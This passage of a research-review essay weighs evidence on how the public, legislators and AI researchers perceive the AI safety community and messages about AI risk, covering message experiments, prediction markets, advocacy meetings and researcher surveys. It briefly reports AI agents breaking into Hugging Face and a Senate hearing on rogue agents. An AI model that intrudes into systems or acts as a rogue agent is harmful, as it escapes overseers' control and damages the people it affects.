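A randomised British trial by Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, 3,467 adults read about various AI harms, and the lab then measured how willing they were to act, according to an EA Forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index seems to be relative to the highest-scoring harm, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post is by a tech founder who argues against leading with extinction, so the trial's own report would be a better guide. The lab's funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, also included plans for an American version, but the post says that no representative study of this kind exists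 for the US.

Extinction came last in both studies, but the most effective message differed. Jobs came first in the American ranking and did only moderately well in the British trial. The American study had no environmental theme, and the countries differ, but the main reason may be that people don't always turn to politics over a worry they find compelling. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. A planned data centre, by contrast, is something local that people can try to stop.

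These results may already be out of date, since the fieldwork for both studies took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Engagious, a consultancy, happened to be testing messages just as the details came out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about each part. The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced those warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the claims about catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering.

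Engagious credits the story for the change, and it may be right, but it did not randomly assign participants to scripts. Some weeks had also passed between the rounds. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that participants liked much better, that AI dehumanises them. Any of these changes could have helped. The opposing script, which praised AI, was easy to beat because its arguments were weak by Engagious' own account. The July groups also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

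Critics of the community also often complain that extinction messages draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered their plans, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Those who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried respondents much more in any case.

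This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers. It's weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and a hearing on extinction may replace a hearing on bias. Like the other message tests, the experiments are about AI as an issue, not the AI safety community.

### Six bets on the pilots

Social science results often seem obvious once people know them. To find out whether anyone could have predicted the results of its pilots, Rethink Priorities opened six markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on the answers to questions. If the price of "effective giving" is 72%, the traders collectively think it has a 72% chance of winning. Four of the six markets favoured the wrong answer.

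| Comparison | Market's favourite | Winner | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective giving or AI safety (UK, liking) | Effective giving, 72% | AI safety | 0.518 |
| EA or global catastrophic risk reduction (UK, liking) | EA, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction | 0.449 |
| Pandemic preparedness or AI safety (UK, wish to learn more) | Pandemic preparedness, 67% | AI safety | 0.449 |
| Effective giving or pandemic preparedness (UK, liking) | Effective giving, 62% | Pandemic preparedness | 0.384 |
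| Global catastrophic risk reduction or existential security (US, name) | Global catastrophic risk reduction, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction | 0.109 |
| Existential risk reduction or longtermism (US, name) | Existential risk reduction, 70% | Existential risk reduction | 0.090 |

The Brier score combines these results into one number. For each question, take the probability that the market gave its favourite, subtract 1 if the favourite won or 0 if it lost, and square the result. The score is the average of the squares:

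(0.518 + 0.449 + 0.449 + 0.384 + 0.109 + 0.090) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33.

Lower scores are better, and perfect forecasts score 0. The traders did worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would score by answering 50% every time.

In all four misses, the traders underrated AI safety or another risk term relative to the alternative. In three, they expected Britons to prefer an EA item to one about risk. In the other, they expected more curiosity about pandemics than about AI. If insiders share these expectations, they are too pessimistic about how AI safety sounds to outsiders, at least compared with EA. Each question was a comparison, so the markets can't show whether the traders thought too little of AI safety or too much of EA.

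However, six questions are very few. A person who tossed a coin for each would get at least four wrong about a third of the time (22 of the 64 possible sequences). Even if the market prices had been accurate and the questions unrelated, the markets would have got at least four wrong about 9% of the time. But the questions were related. All four misses came from the same British survey, and a trader who believed that charity sounds nicer than catastrophe would have got three of them wrong for that one reason, so the markets tested perhaps two or three separate beliefs.

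The traders weren't a sample of insiders either. One of the six markets, *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, seems to have had only 13 traders. Some of them were probably insiders, since Manifold is popular with rationalists and effective altruists, but nobody checked. The traders did have the exact descriptions that the British respondents had read, so unfamiliarity with the wording doesn't explain their mistakes.

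Rethink Priorities also chose the questions after seeing the results, and included only statistically significant differences. This made it easy to tell who was right, but a researcher who knows the results may unintentionally choose questions with surprising answers. Rethink Priorities suggested opening more markets before the data arrive, which would remove this problem. Recruiting known insiders and recording each person's forecast would also show whether the people who do the community's outreach predict better than the rest.

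### Professionals don't predict much better

Hiring someone who persuades people for a living probably wouldn't solve this, judging by *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 172 real messages on 21 issues, including border security and student debt. One message supported legal cannabis by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans favoured it. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked everyone for their opinions. They measured how well each message persuaded by comparing the opinions of readers and non-readers.

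Then 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted these effects, as did 21,247 members of the public. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 91% of the professionals had been directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals had no meaningful advantage. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved predictions.

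The study is far larger than the six markets, but its forecasters predicted changes of opinion on political issues, whereas the Manifold traders predicted which of two phrases people would like more. Changes of opinion are probably harder to predict because most messages persuade only a few people and the differences between them are small. None of the messages concerned the AI safety community or EA, but insiders who write about AI policy face much the same task as these professionals, usually with less practice.

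Experts sometimes do better than this. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results. But every group expected the messages to work better than they did. This was also a much smaller test, with seven messages rather than 172. Expertise may help with some kinds of message, but a communications expert who is sure which slogan will work best is probably overconfident.

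### Communities that misjudge themselves

In the last two surveys, members of a community estimated what their own colleagues believe, so the results provide no direct evidence about how outsiders see the community. They are relevant because insiders meet their colleagues all the time and should find their beliefs easier to judge than those of strangers.

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Respondents said how much they agreed with a series of statements and then predicted how their community would answer. Effective altruists expected their community to rate AI and existential risk 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the average rating was 3.84. They expected more than 40% to agree that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's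 primary focus, but about a quarter did. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how many of their peers consider high intelligence the most important quality for having an impact.

Most of the alignment researchers didn't expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, within five years, but they wrongly thought that their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected colleagues to see progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research. But they predicted very well which research directions their colleagues considered promising, perhaps because they see which projects their colleagues choose to work on.

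Moss objected to the findings about EA's priorities. He wrote that the larger EA Survey included more than 500 people employed by EA organisations and more than 800 doing direct work, and that these people put AI risk and biosecurity above global poverty and animal welfare. He also questioned the wording, because a respondent can call every cause "promising", or may use the word for something young and untested. A respondent may also want most of the money to go to AI risk without wanting EA to have a "primary focus" on it.

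AE Studio replied that it had deliberately recruited people active in a cause for more than five hours a week, and that the two surveys had asked different questions. It also argued that its respondents had mispredicted one another, whatever the best wording might be. I find Moss's objection stronger because it undermines the mispredictions too. Respondents predicted the views of the EA community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the views of its own respondents. If those respondents were unusual, a correct prediction about the community would have counted as a mistake. AE Studio acknowledged that the predictions were closer to an earlier EA Survey result than to its own. The error about intelligence could be real, since Moss offered no rival data on it, but it comes from the same sample.

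The way AE Studio recruited people may have made that sample unrepresentative. It advertised on the EA Forum and LessWrong and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. One respondent to the alignment survey said they took it partly because AI Safety Camp, a training programme, needed the money, and doubted that they counted as an alignment researcher. Only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, so such responses probably didn't distort the results much.

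*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Most of these researchers are outsiders to AI safety. The target population was the about 6,300 people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them took part. They gave their views on a list of statements and then estimated, in bands of 20 percentage points, how many of their peers would agree.

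The largest error concerned the claim that existing methods, given enough computing power and data, will solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues considered most NLP research to be of dubious scientific value. The actual share was 67%, 19 points higher than predicted. But they knew that opinion was split on whether artificial general intelligence should be an important concern for the field, and 58% said yes.

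The researchers who took part weren't typical of the field. For example, 58% worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of its professional association. But this can't explain the error about scaling. Even if everyone who agreed with the claim had worked outside the US, correcting the balance of countries would raise agreement only from 17% to about 26%. Averaging the predictions explains some of the error, because people who have no idea tend to choose the middle band, which pulls the average towards 50%. But a pull towards 50% can't explain why respondents underestimated support for ideas from linguistics, which about half of them thought necessary for some important problems.

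More confident respondents did not predict more accurately. Those who were completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, while those who were slightly confident were the most accurate group, missing by 18.5. Michael and colleagues had considered leaving out the predictions of less confident people, but kept them after finding that these people did better. Only about 16 respondents were completely confident, so the survey doesn't show that confidence makes people worse at predicting their colleagues' answers, but it gives no sign that confidence makes them better.

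## Interviewing policymakers and their staff

*Pulse* started with thousands of respondents and ended with a few dozen who knew what EA is. That method won't work for officials, because Congress has only 535 voting members, they rarely answer questionnaires, and an intern may fill in the ones that come back. An average would also mislead, because one committee chair can hold up a bill that fifty other members like. An official's view of the AI safety community also depends on her party and her job. An aide to a Republican senator may have found a safety group's briefing useful and still keep the senator away from the group now that the White House attacks EA. She can explain both in an interview, but not by ticking a box.

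Advocates have many conversations with policymakers and their staff, and often publish what they learned. But they go in to persuade, and a study of what officials think would be run differently in nearly every way.

### Designing the study

The researcher first needs a list of people to sample from that the community didn't draw up. For Congress, she could list the aide who handles technology in every member's office, along with the staff of the committees that deal with AI. She would then group them by party, chamber and seniority, and pick names at random within each group. The list must include offices that have attacked the community and offices that declined to meet it. Advocacy groups could help identify the offices that declined by sharing their records of unanswered emails.

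Some people will refuse the researcher as well, and she should report how many. Suppose she is testing the claim that most congressional aides who have met the community would take a second meeting. She approaches 120 such aides, 40 agree to an interview, and 28 of the 40 would take the meeting. That is 70% of those interviewed, but the true share of all 120 could be anywhere from 23% (28 ÷ 120), if none of the other 80 would take it, to 90% (108 ÷ 120), if all of them would. She can narrow this range by emailing that single question to the 80 who refused. If 30 of them answer and 12 say yes, the true share is between 33% and 75%, which still isn't enough to confirm the claim.

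The interviewer shouldn't work for the community or hope for a job in it. An aide who has gone to a safety group's happy hours is unlikely to tell its staff that their proposals are naive. A political scientist or a pair of former staffers, one from each party, would do better. If an AI safety funder pays for the study, respondents are entitled to know, though knowing may lead some of them to soften their criticism. It helps if the funder never sees the transcripts.

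Officials also need a promise of non-attribution, which means the researcher may publish what they told her but not who they are. She has to describe them loosely enough that readers can't identify them. "A Republican Senate aide" could be any of hundreds of people, but "a Republican counsel on the subcommittee that held the hearing" may be only one.

Open questions come before any names, for the same reason that *Pulse* described EA last. A half-hour interview might go like this:

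1. Which issues took up most of your time last month?
2. Where does AI come up in your work, if it does?
3. When you need to understand something about AI quickly, whom do you call?
4. Who comes to mind as warning about the dangers of AI? What do you make of them?
5. Here are ten organisations, some of which you may not know. Which have you dealt with, and what happened the last time?
6. Out of ten offices like yours, how many would take a meeting with this group? What would they say about it afterwards?
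7. Would your boss mind being seen with them?
8. Have you heard of effective altruism? Does it have anything to do with the groups we've discussed?
9. Who would disagree with what you've told me?

The third question is probably more useful than any rating. If an aide speaks warmly of the community but never thinks of calling it, she doesn't rely on it. The sixth lets her report criticism without presenting it as her own, since "some offices think they're a cult" is easier to say than "I think they're a cult". Her answer should also include a number, which the researcher can compare with what other offices report about themselves. EA comes up late because an earlier mention could create the association the researcher is trying to measure. The last question leads to people the community's friends wouldn't have recommended.

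Two coders then read the transcripts separately and mark, say, every interview in which the official distrusts the community's motives. They should write down what counts as distrust before they start. Simple agreement between coders can look better than it is, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If each coder finds distrust in 30% of interviews, they would agree by chance 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is

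(0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64,

which is decent but suggests that the definition needs work.

The researcher also needs a rule for when to stop. A common one is to continue within each group, such as House Republicans, until several interviews in a row produce no new kind of answer. If one official in ten holds some view, the chance that a random sample of n officials includes nobody who holds it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten interviews and 4% for thirty. *Talking to Congress*, a project on whether messages from constituents are worth sending, drew on ten discussions with current and former congressional staff. That is enough to learn how an office handles its mail, but a study of that size could easily miss a minority who strongly dislike the community.

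### Staffers in Washington

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, is an early account of meetings with staffers and is now mostly of historical interest. Akash, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had about 50–70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. He had sent a mass email to aides who covered technology, and the number of replies impressed him. He thought that Congress had few settled opinions on AI and that many people there wanted to learn, but a reader who had tried the same work replied that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen. Akash usually mentioned loss of control as one threat among several, so his meetings didn't test how staffers react to someone who talks mainly about extinction.

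Akash also asked other people who worked on AI governance about their dealings with Congress. The vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer, so any beliefs they had about the mood there didn't come from staffers.

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group that has since closed for lack of money, held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that it met most of the aides responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for half an hour. If so, his account is less skewed than most toward sympathetic offices. He was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, or had never heard anyone argue it calmly. Aides showed interest in mandatory security audits and invited his team back, but when the team raised a ban or pause on research into superintelligence (AI far more capable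 than people), it got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. Aides also kept asking what other groups thought of a proposal, since most offices want to support only bills that could pass.

Green-Lowe was appealing for donations with about a month of funding left, so he had good reason to describe these relationships as strong, but he included some unflattering details. Even the most unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, he wrote, because humouring them is easier than offending them. Many staff had also worked hard to get catastrophic risk into two congressional reports on AI, but by Green-Lowe's account, the words "existential" and "alignment" appear only in two footnotes, which dismiss existential risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

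### British parliamentarians and the word "extinction"

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published more numbers on meetings with policymakers than anyone else. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described her meetings with members of the House of Commons (MPs), the unelected House of Lords (peers) and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings (*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the other legislatures 22%, and only 14 of the briefings were for staff alone. Most of the politicians she met in the first round had done little more with AI than try ChatGPT on simple tasks, and one staffer told her it was only good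 for chicken recipes.

García Martínez warns other advocates that British politicians are too polite to say when a meeting has wasted their time. She therefore judges meetings by what politicians do afterwards, above all whether they sign ControlAI's campaign statement. In the first 70 or so briefings, one in three did. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reports 125 signatories by May 2026 and a success rate of about 48.5% in meetings with politicians who weren't already supporters. Members of a group with close ties to ControlAI wrote the assessment, as it discloses, but Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters.

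Before the campaign took off, staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and she sometimes believed them. They misjudged their own colleagues, but by less than it sounds. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sit in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 47 of the 650 MPs (7%) signed.

The wording of the statement may also have helped. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks. The signatory then claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules. An MP who signs takes a public position on the issue, which is a much stronger commitment than agreeing in a meeting. But an MP can sign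 without having any opinion of the AI safety community, or even of ControlAI.

The 125 supporters also didn't all decide independently. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. This is how campaigns are meant to grow, but it means the count partly measures momentum. Politicians were also hearing about the danger from other people. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a question to the government about keeping advanced AI controllable, and the question cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could reflect better briefings, more colleagues on the list or more alarming news.

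### Nate Soares and the officials who won't be quoted

Soares, MIRI's president, believes insiders get a poor response partly because they understate their views. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official their real worries. The boldest worry anyone raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

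One dinner is weak evidence, and Soares isn't free to share the details of others. His account of asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, is better evidence because it includes those who said no. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Among people they had some remote personal connection to, nearly everyone responded well. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but at the time of the essay none of them would endorse it publicly.

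Five out of seven is a high rate, but even if Soares had picked the seven at random, it would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. He tried to keep a table of all the requests, which would have been useful here, but it "devolved into chaos". The praise was also for a book about AI risk, so it doesn't show what these people thought of MIRI or the wider community.

Soares describes two cases in which he and his friends read the same event differently. The first was California's SB 1047, a bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. It lost most of its force in the legislature and was then vetoed. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because its backers hadn't said plainly that people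 might die. In the second case, an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause AI if it got out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, since China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but he thought it was a good one because Vance was at least considering the problem. If they had written coding rules in advance, they would have had to say which answers they would count as bad.

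According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, members of Congress crowded into Soares's meeting after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and Soares thought they were asking for the first time questions as basic as what to do. The break-in at Hugging Face and the resignation seem to have made them want to listen, though the book had already prepared at least one member, Representative Casar. If Soares was right, they hadn't been quietly waiting for someone to speak bluntly.

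### Did insiders underestimate officials?

Officials took all of these advocates more seriously than insiders had expected. The book got a better response than Soares had hoped for, and the friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept. But none of these accounts includes a numerical forecast like those of the Manifold traders, so nobody can say how large the error was.

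The accounts probably also make officials look more receptive than they are. Advocates meet only those who agree to meet them, and ControlAI's success rates leave out every politician who never answered an email. Those who do agree have reasons to be friendly, because a safety group can offer an aide free expert advice, draft text for a bill or a supportive quote, and she gains nothing by insulting it. The writers also had reasons to sound hopeful. Green-Lowe needed donations, Soares wanted readers to pre-order the book, and García Martínez was encouraging others to take up advocacy. A group whose meetings all went badly would be less likely to publish its lessons.

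How receptive officials seem also depends on what an advocate asks of them. The staffers Green-Lowe described stopped engaging when a ban on superintelligence was mentioned, yet British MPs were publicly calling for one in December 2025, months after he wrote. The two countries differ, and attitudes may have changed. Another likely reason for the contrast is that ControlAI mostly met politicians, while the Center for AI Policy mostly met aides, whose job includes protecting their bosses from ideas that could embarrass them.

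The signatures ControlAI has collected from politicians disprove the most pessimistic belief, that no serious politician will be associated with talk of extinction, but they don't show that most politicians would listen.

### Attacks from officials

In 2023, journalists rather than officials led the criticism. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI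 and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon replied that it pursued no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

Most of the critics in Politico's report worked outside Congress, and the offices that employed the fellows were more guarded. Senator Richard Blumenthal's spokesperson stressed that the senator makes his own decisions, and Senator Todd Young's said that his fellow had little to do with AI policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's said that his office benefits from fellows' expertise. None of the offices that answered disowned its fellow, but they seem to have felt they had to explain the connection. Their answers are useful because they were answering a reporter's awkward questions rather than talking to someone from the AI safety community.

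Later, members of the Trump administration attacked EA themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that organisations tied to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation (AFP). By April 2026 he had left his formal role leading AI policy (Smith, 2026, *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*). The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", seemingly unprompted, according to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*. The secretary of war called EA "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted in Hindustan Times.

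The White House memo circulated in the last full week of September. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that the memo called EA catastrophist, globalist, cult-like and at odds with the administration's economic and nationalist agenda. AFP quotes the memo as accusing effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", presumably a reference to the movement's work on animal welfare. Trump himself has called the risk from AI a hoax.

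The slogan and the memo attack EA by name, while Trump's remark dismisses AI risk as an issue. Sacks came closest to attacking the AI safety community, because many of its organisations have EA funding and want tougher rules. An official who reads the memo is unlikely to check who funds whom, so the attacks on EA may also harm the image of insiders who have no connection with it.

Public attacks are no more reliable than politeness as a guide to private opinion. An official in this administration may mock EA to please her superiors, just as an aide may praise a briefing to keep a useful contact. The Economist's editorial takes the attacks as a sign of EA's influence, and suggests that critics find EA's members easier to attack than its arguments. That may be right, but even insincere attacks matter, because they give a Republican aide who liked the community last year a reason not to return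 its calls.

The hostility may also be concentrated in the executive branch. At about the same time, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents and heard from Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whose organisations test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. An observer whom Mowshowitz quotes found senators of both parties well informed and in favour of new legislation. One senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The observer was delighted, but admitted that this was one hearing with a small part of Congress. Researchers would reach very different conclusions depending on whether they interviewed only White House staff or only that subcommittee's staff.

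### Checking what officials say against what they do

Praise costs an official nothing, so researchers should also look for behaviour that does cost something.

| Behaviour | What it costs the office | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a first meeting | Half an hour of a junior aide's time | Nearly any group can get one |
| Asking a group for advice | Senior staff time and some trust | Legislative directors and committee counsels consulted the Center for AI Policy, according to Green-Lowe |
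| Using a group's text | Responsibility for the text | Three offices accepted the Center's edits to draft bills |
| Citing a group publicly | Embarrassment if the group falls out of favour | Three offices quoted the Center in press releases |
| Hiring someone from its network | A salary | Some offices hired their Horizon fellows |
| Voting for its proposals | Anger from opponents and donors | California's legislature passed a weakened SB 1047 |

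It matters who asks for a repeat meeting. Green-Lowe said that senior staff routinely contacted his group for its opinion, which is better evidence of their interest than the 406 meetings. García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, but 140 were first briefings, so she had few follow-ups. Several politicians went on to raise superintelligence in debates without needing another briefing, so the small number of follow-ups doesn't necessarily mean that politicians lost interest.

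Hosting a Horizon fellow is weak evidence that an office approves of the AI safety community, because the office doesn't have to pay the fellow. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and reported that many fellows later received full-time offers from their hosts or elsewhere in government. An office that starts paying a fellow values that person but may not value the community, and a source told the paper that some fellows are sceptical of EA. The article also presents the job offers as a sign of EA's influence, so critics can use hiring that an insider would count as success to attack the community.

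Supporting draft legislation can also take little commitment. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had written, but it was a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Andrea writes in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI's work in Canada led to parliamentary hearings at which several insiders testified. A committee that spends time hearing witnesses has done more than an MP who signs a statement, though it hasn't committed itself to the witnesses' policies.

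Ministers' diaries are another useful record. In British government disclosures covering late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies on AI-related subjects, and about one with ControlAI. The gap partly reflects ControlAI's choice to concentrate on politicians outside the government, but ControlAI's 125 signatures could make an insider think the group had more access to power than it did. lgonza also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. One, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the law three and a half years after the campaign began.

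Legislators risk more by voting than by any other behaviour, but their votes reveal less about how they see the community than insiders may hope. Party leaders tell legislators how to vote on many bills, and a vote, like a signature, expresses a position on the issue rather than an opinion of the community. A researcher would therefore collect each office's record before the interview and compare it with the answers. If an aide says that she values a safety group's advice but her office hasn't replied to its last four emails, the coders should record the praise as politeness.

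## What other AI researchers and outside scholars say

AI researchers who work on other subjects need little from the AI safety community, so they have less reason to flatter it than a congressional aide who wants a safety group's help with a bill. They can also judge its technical claims better than an aide can. Insiders like to cite the AI professors who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but those professors chose to sign it, so someone has to survey the field to learn what the rest of it thinks.

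### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They work at University College London, in a department that studies how science and society affect each other. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers since 2020 from a preprint site, and emailed a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

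One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
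| **Existential risk** | **3.4%** |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that existential risk had low salience among AI researchers in mid-2024. But it doesn't show that they reject the risk, because each person could name only one worry. Similarly, only 10.6% named malicious use, which doesn't mean the rest are unconcerned about it.

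A hypothetical researcher who writes software that reads X-rays might think there is a one-in-eight chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century, but write "fake videos" because her mother already believes them. If all 3,718 people had thought and answered as she did, existential risk would have scored 0%, even though each of them gave it a one-in-eight chance.

The categories also split up the community's concerns. Answers about AI systems that don't share human interests went under alignment and control, while superintelligence, human disempowerment, existential risk and unspecified safety problems each had their own category. These five categories add up to 12%. That is an upper limit on the share of answers about extinction, since an answer could fall into several categories and not all of these answers were about extinction.

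About half the sample agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. These researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Insiders who expect them to be natural allies may therefore be mistaken.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the British public, using a 2023 government survey. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, though those in Britain answered much like the rest. Nobody asked the public the "one thing" question, so we can't tell from the 3%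 whether researchers worry less about extinction than other people do.

### Questions that would show whether they reject the risk

To find out whether AI researchers reject existential risk, a pollster should ask about it separately from other harms. She could offer answers ranging from "it can't happen" through "possible, but too unlikely to work on" to "it should be among the field's top priorities", along with "I don't know". She could also ask whether the field should spend more or less effort on it than it does now.

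In an earlier survey, 2,778 AI researchers were asked for a probability instead. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that about 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they could see the future, and note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The criticism is fair, since a precise percentage can hide that someone is guessing. But the 40% and the 3% are compatible, because Priya would count towards the first figure and not the second. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

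All these questions measure researchers' views on issues. To learn what researchers think of the AI safety community, a pollster would have to ask about its work and its people. For example, the pollster could ask researchers whether they have recently read an AI safety paper and whether they would advise a good student to join the field.

### How well they know the safety field's ideas

Field came closer to this by testing how familiar AI experts are with ideas from AI safety. The survey was part of a fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme for AI safety research. ERA also paid for the survey, so it wasn't fully independent of insiders. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part.

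| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
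| *Empirical risk minimization* | *Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data* | *43%* |
| *Logistic regression* | *A standard method for estimating the probability of an outcome* | *2%* |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% knew nothing about it, though some of them had heard the name. Similarly, 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, which machine learning courses teach. Many experts don't know terms from outside their own specialism. They may also know the idea without the term, since 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

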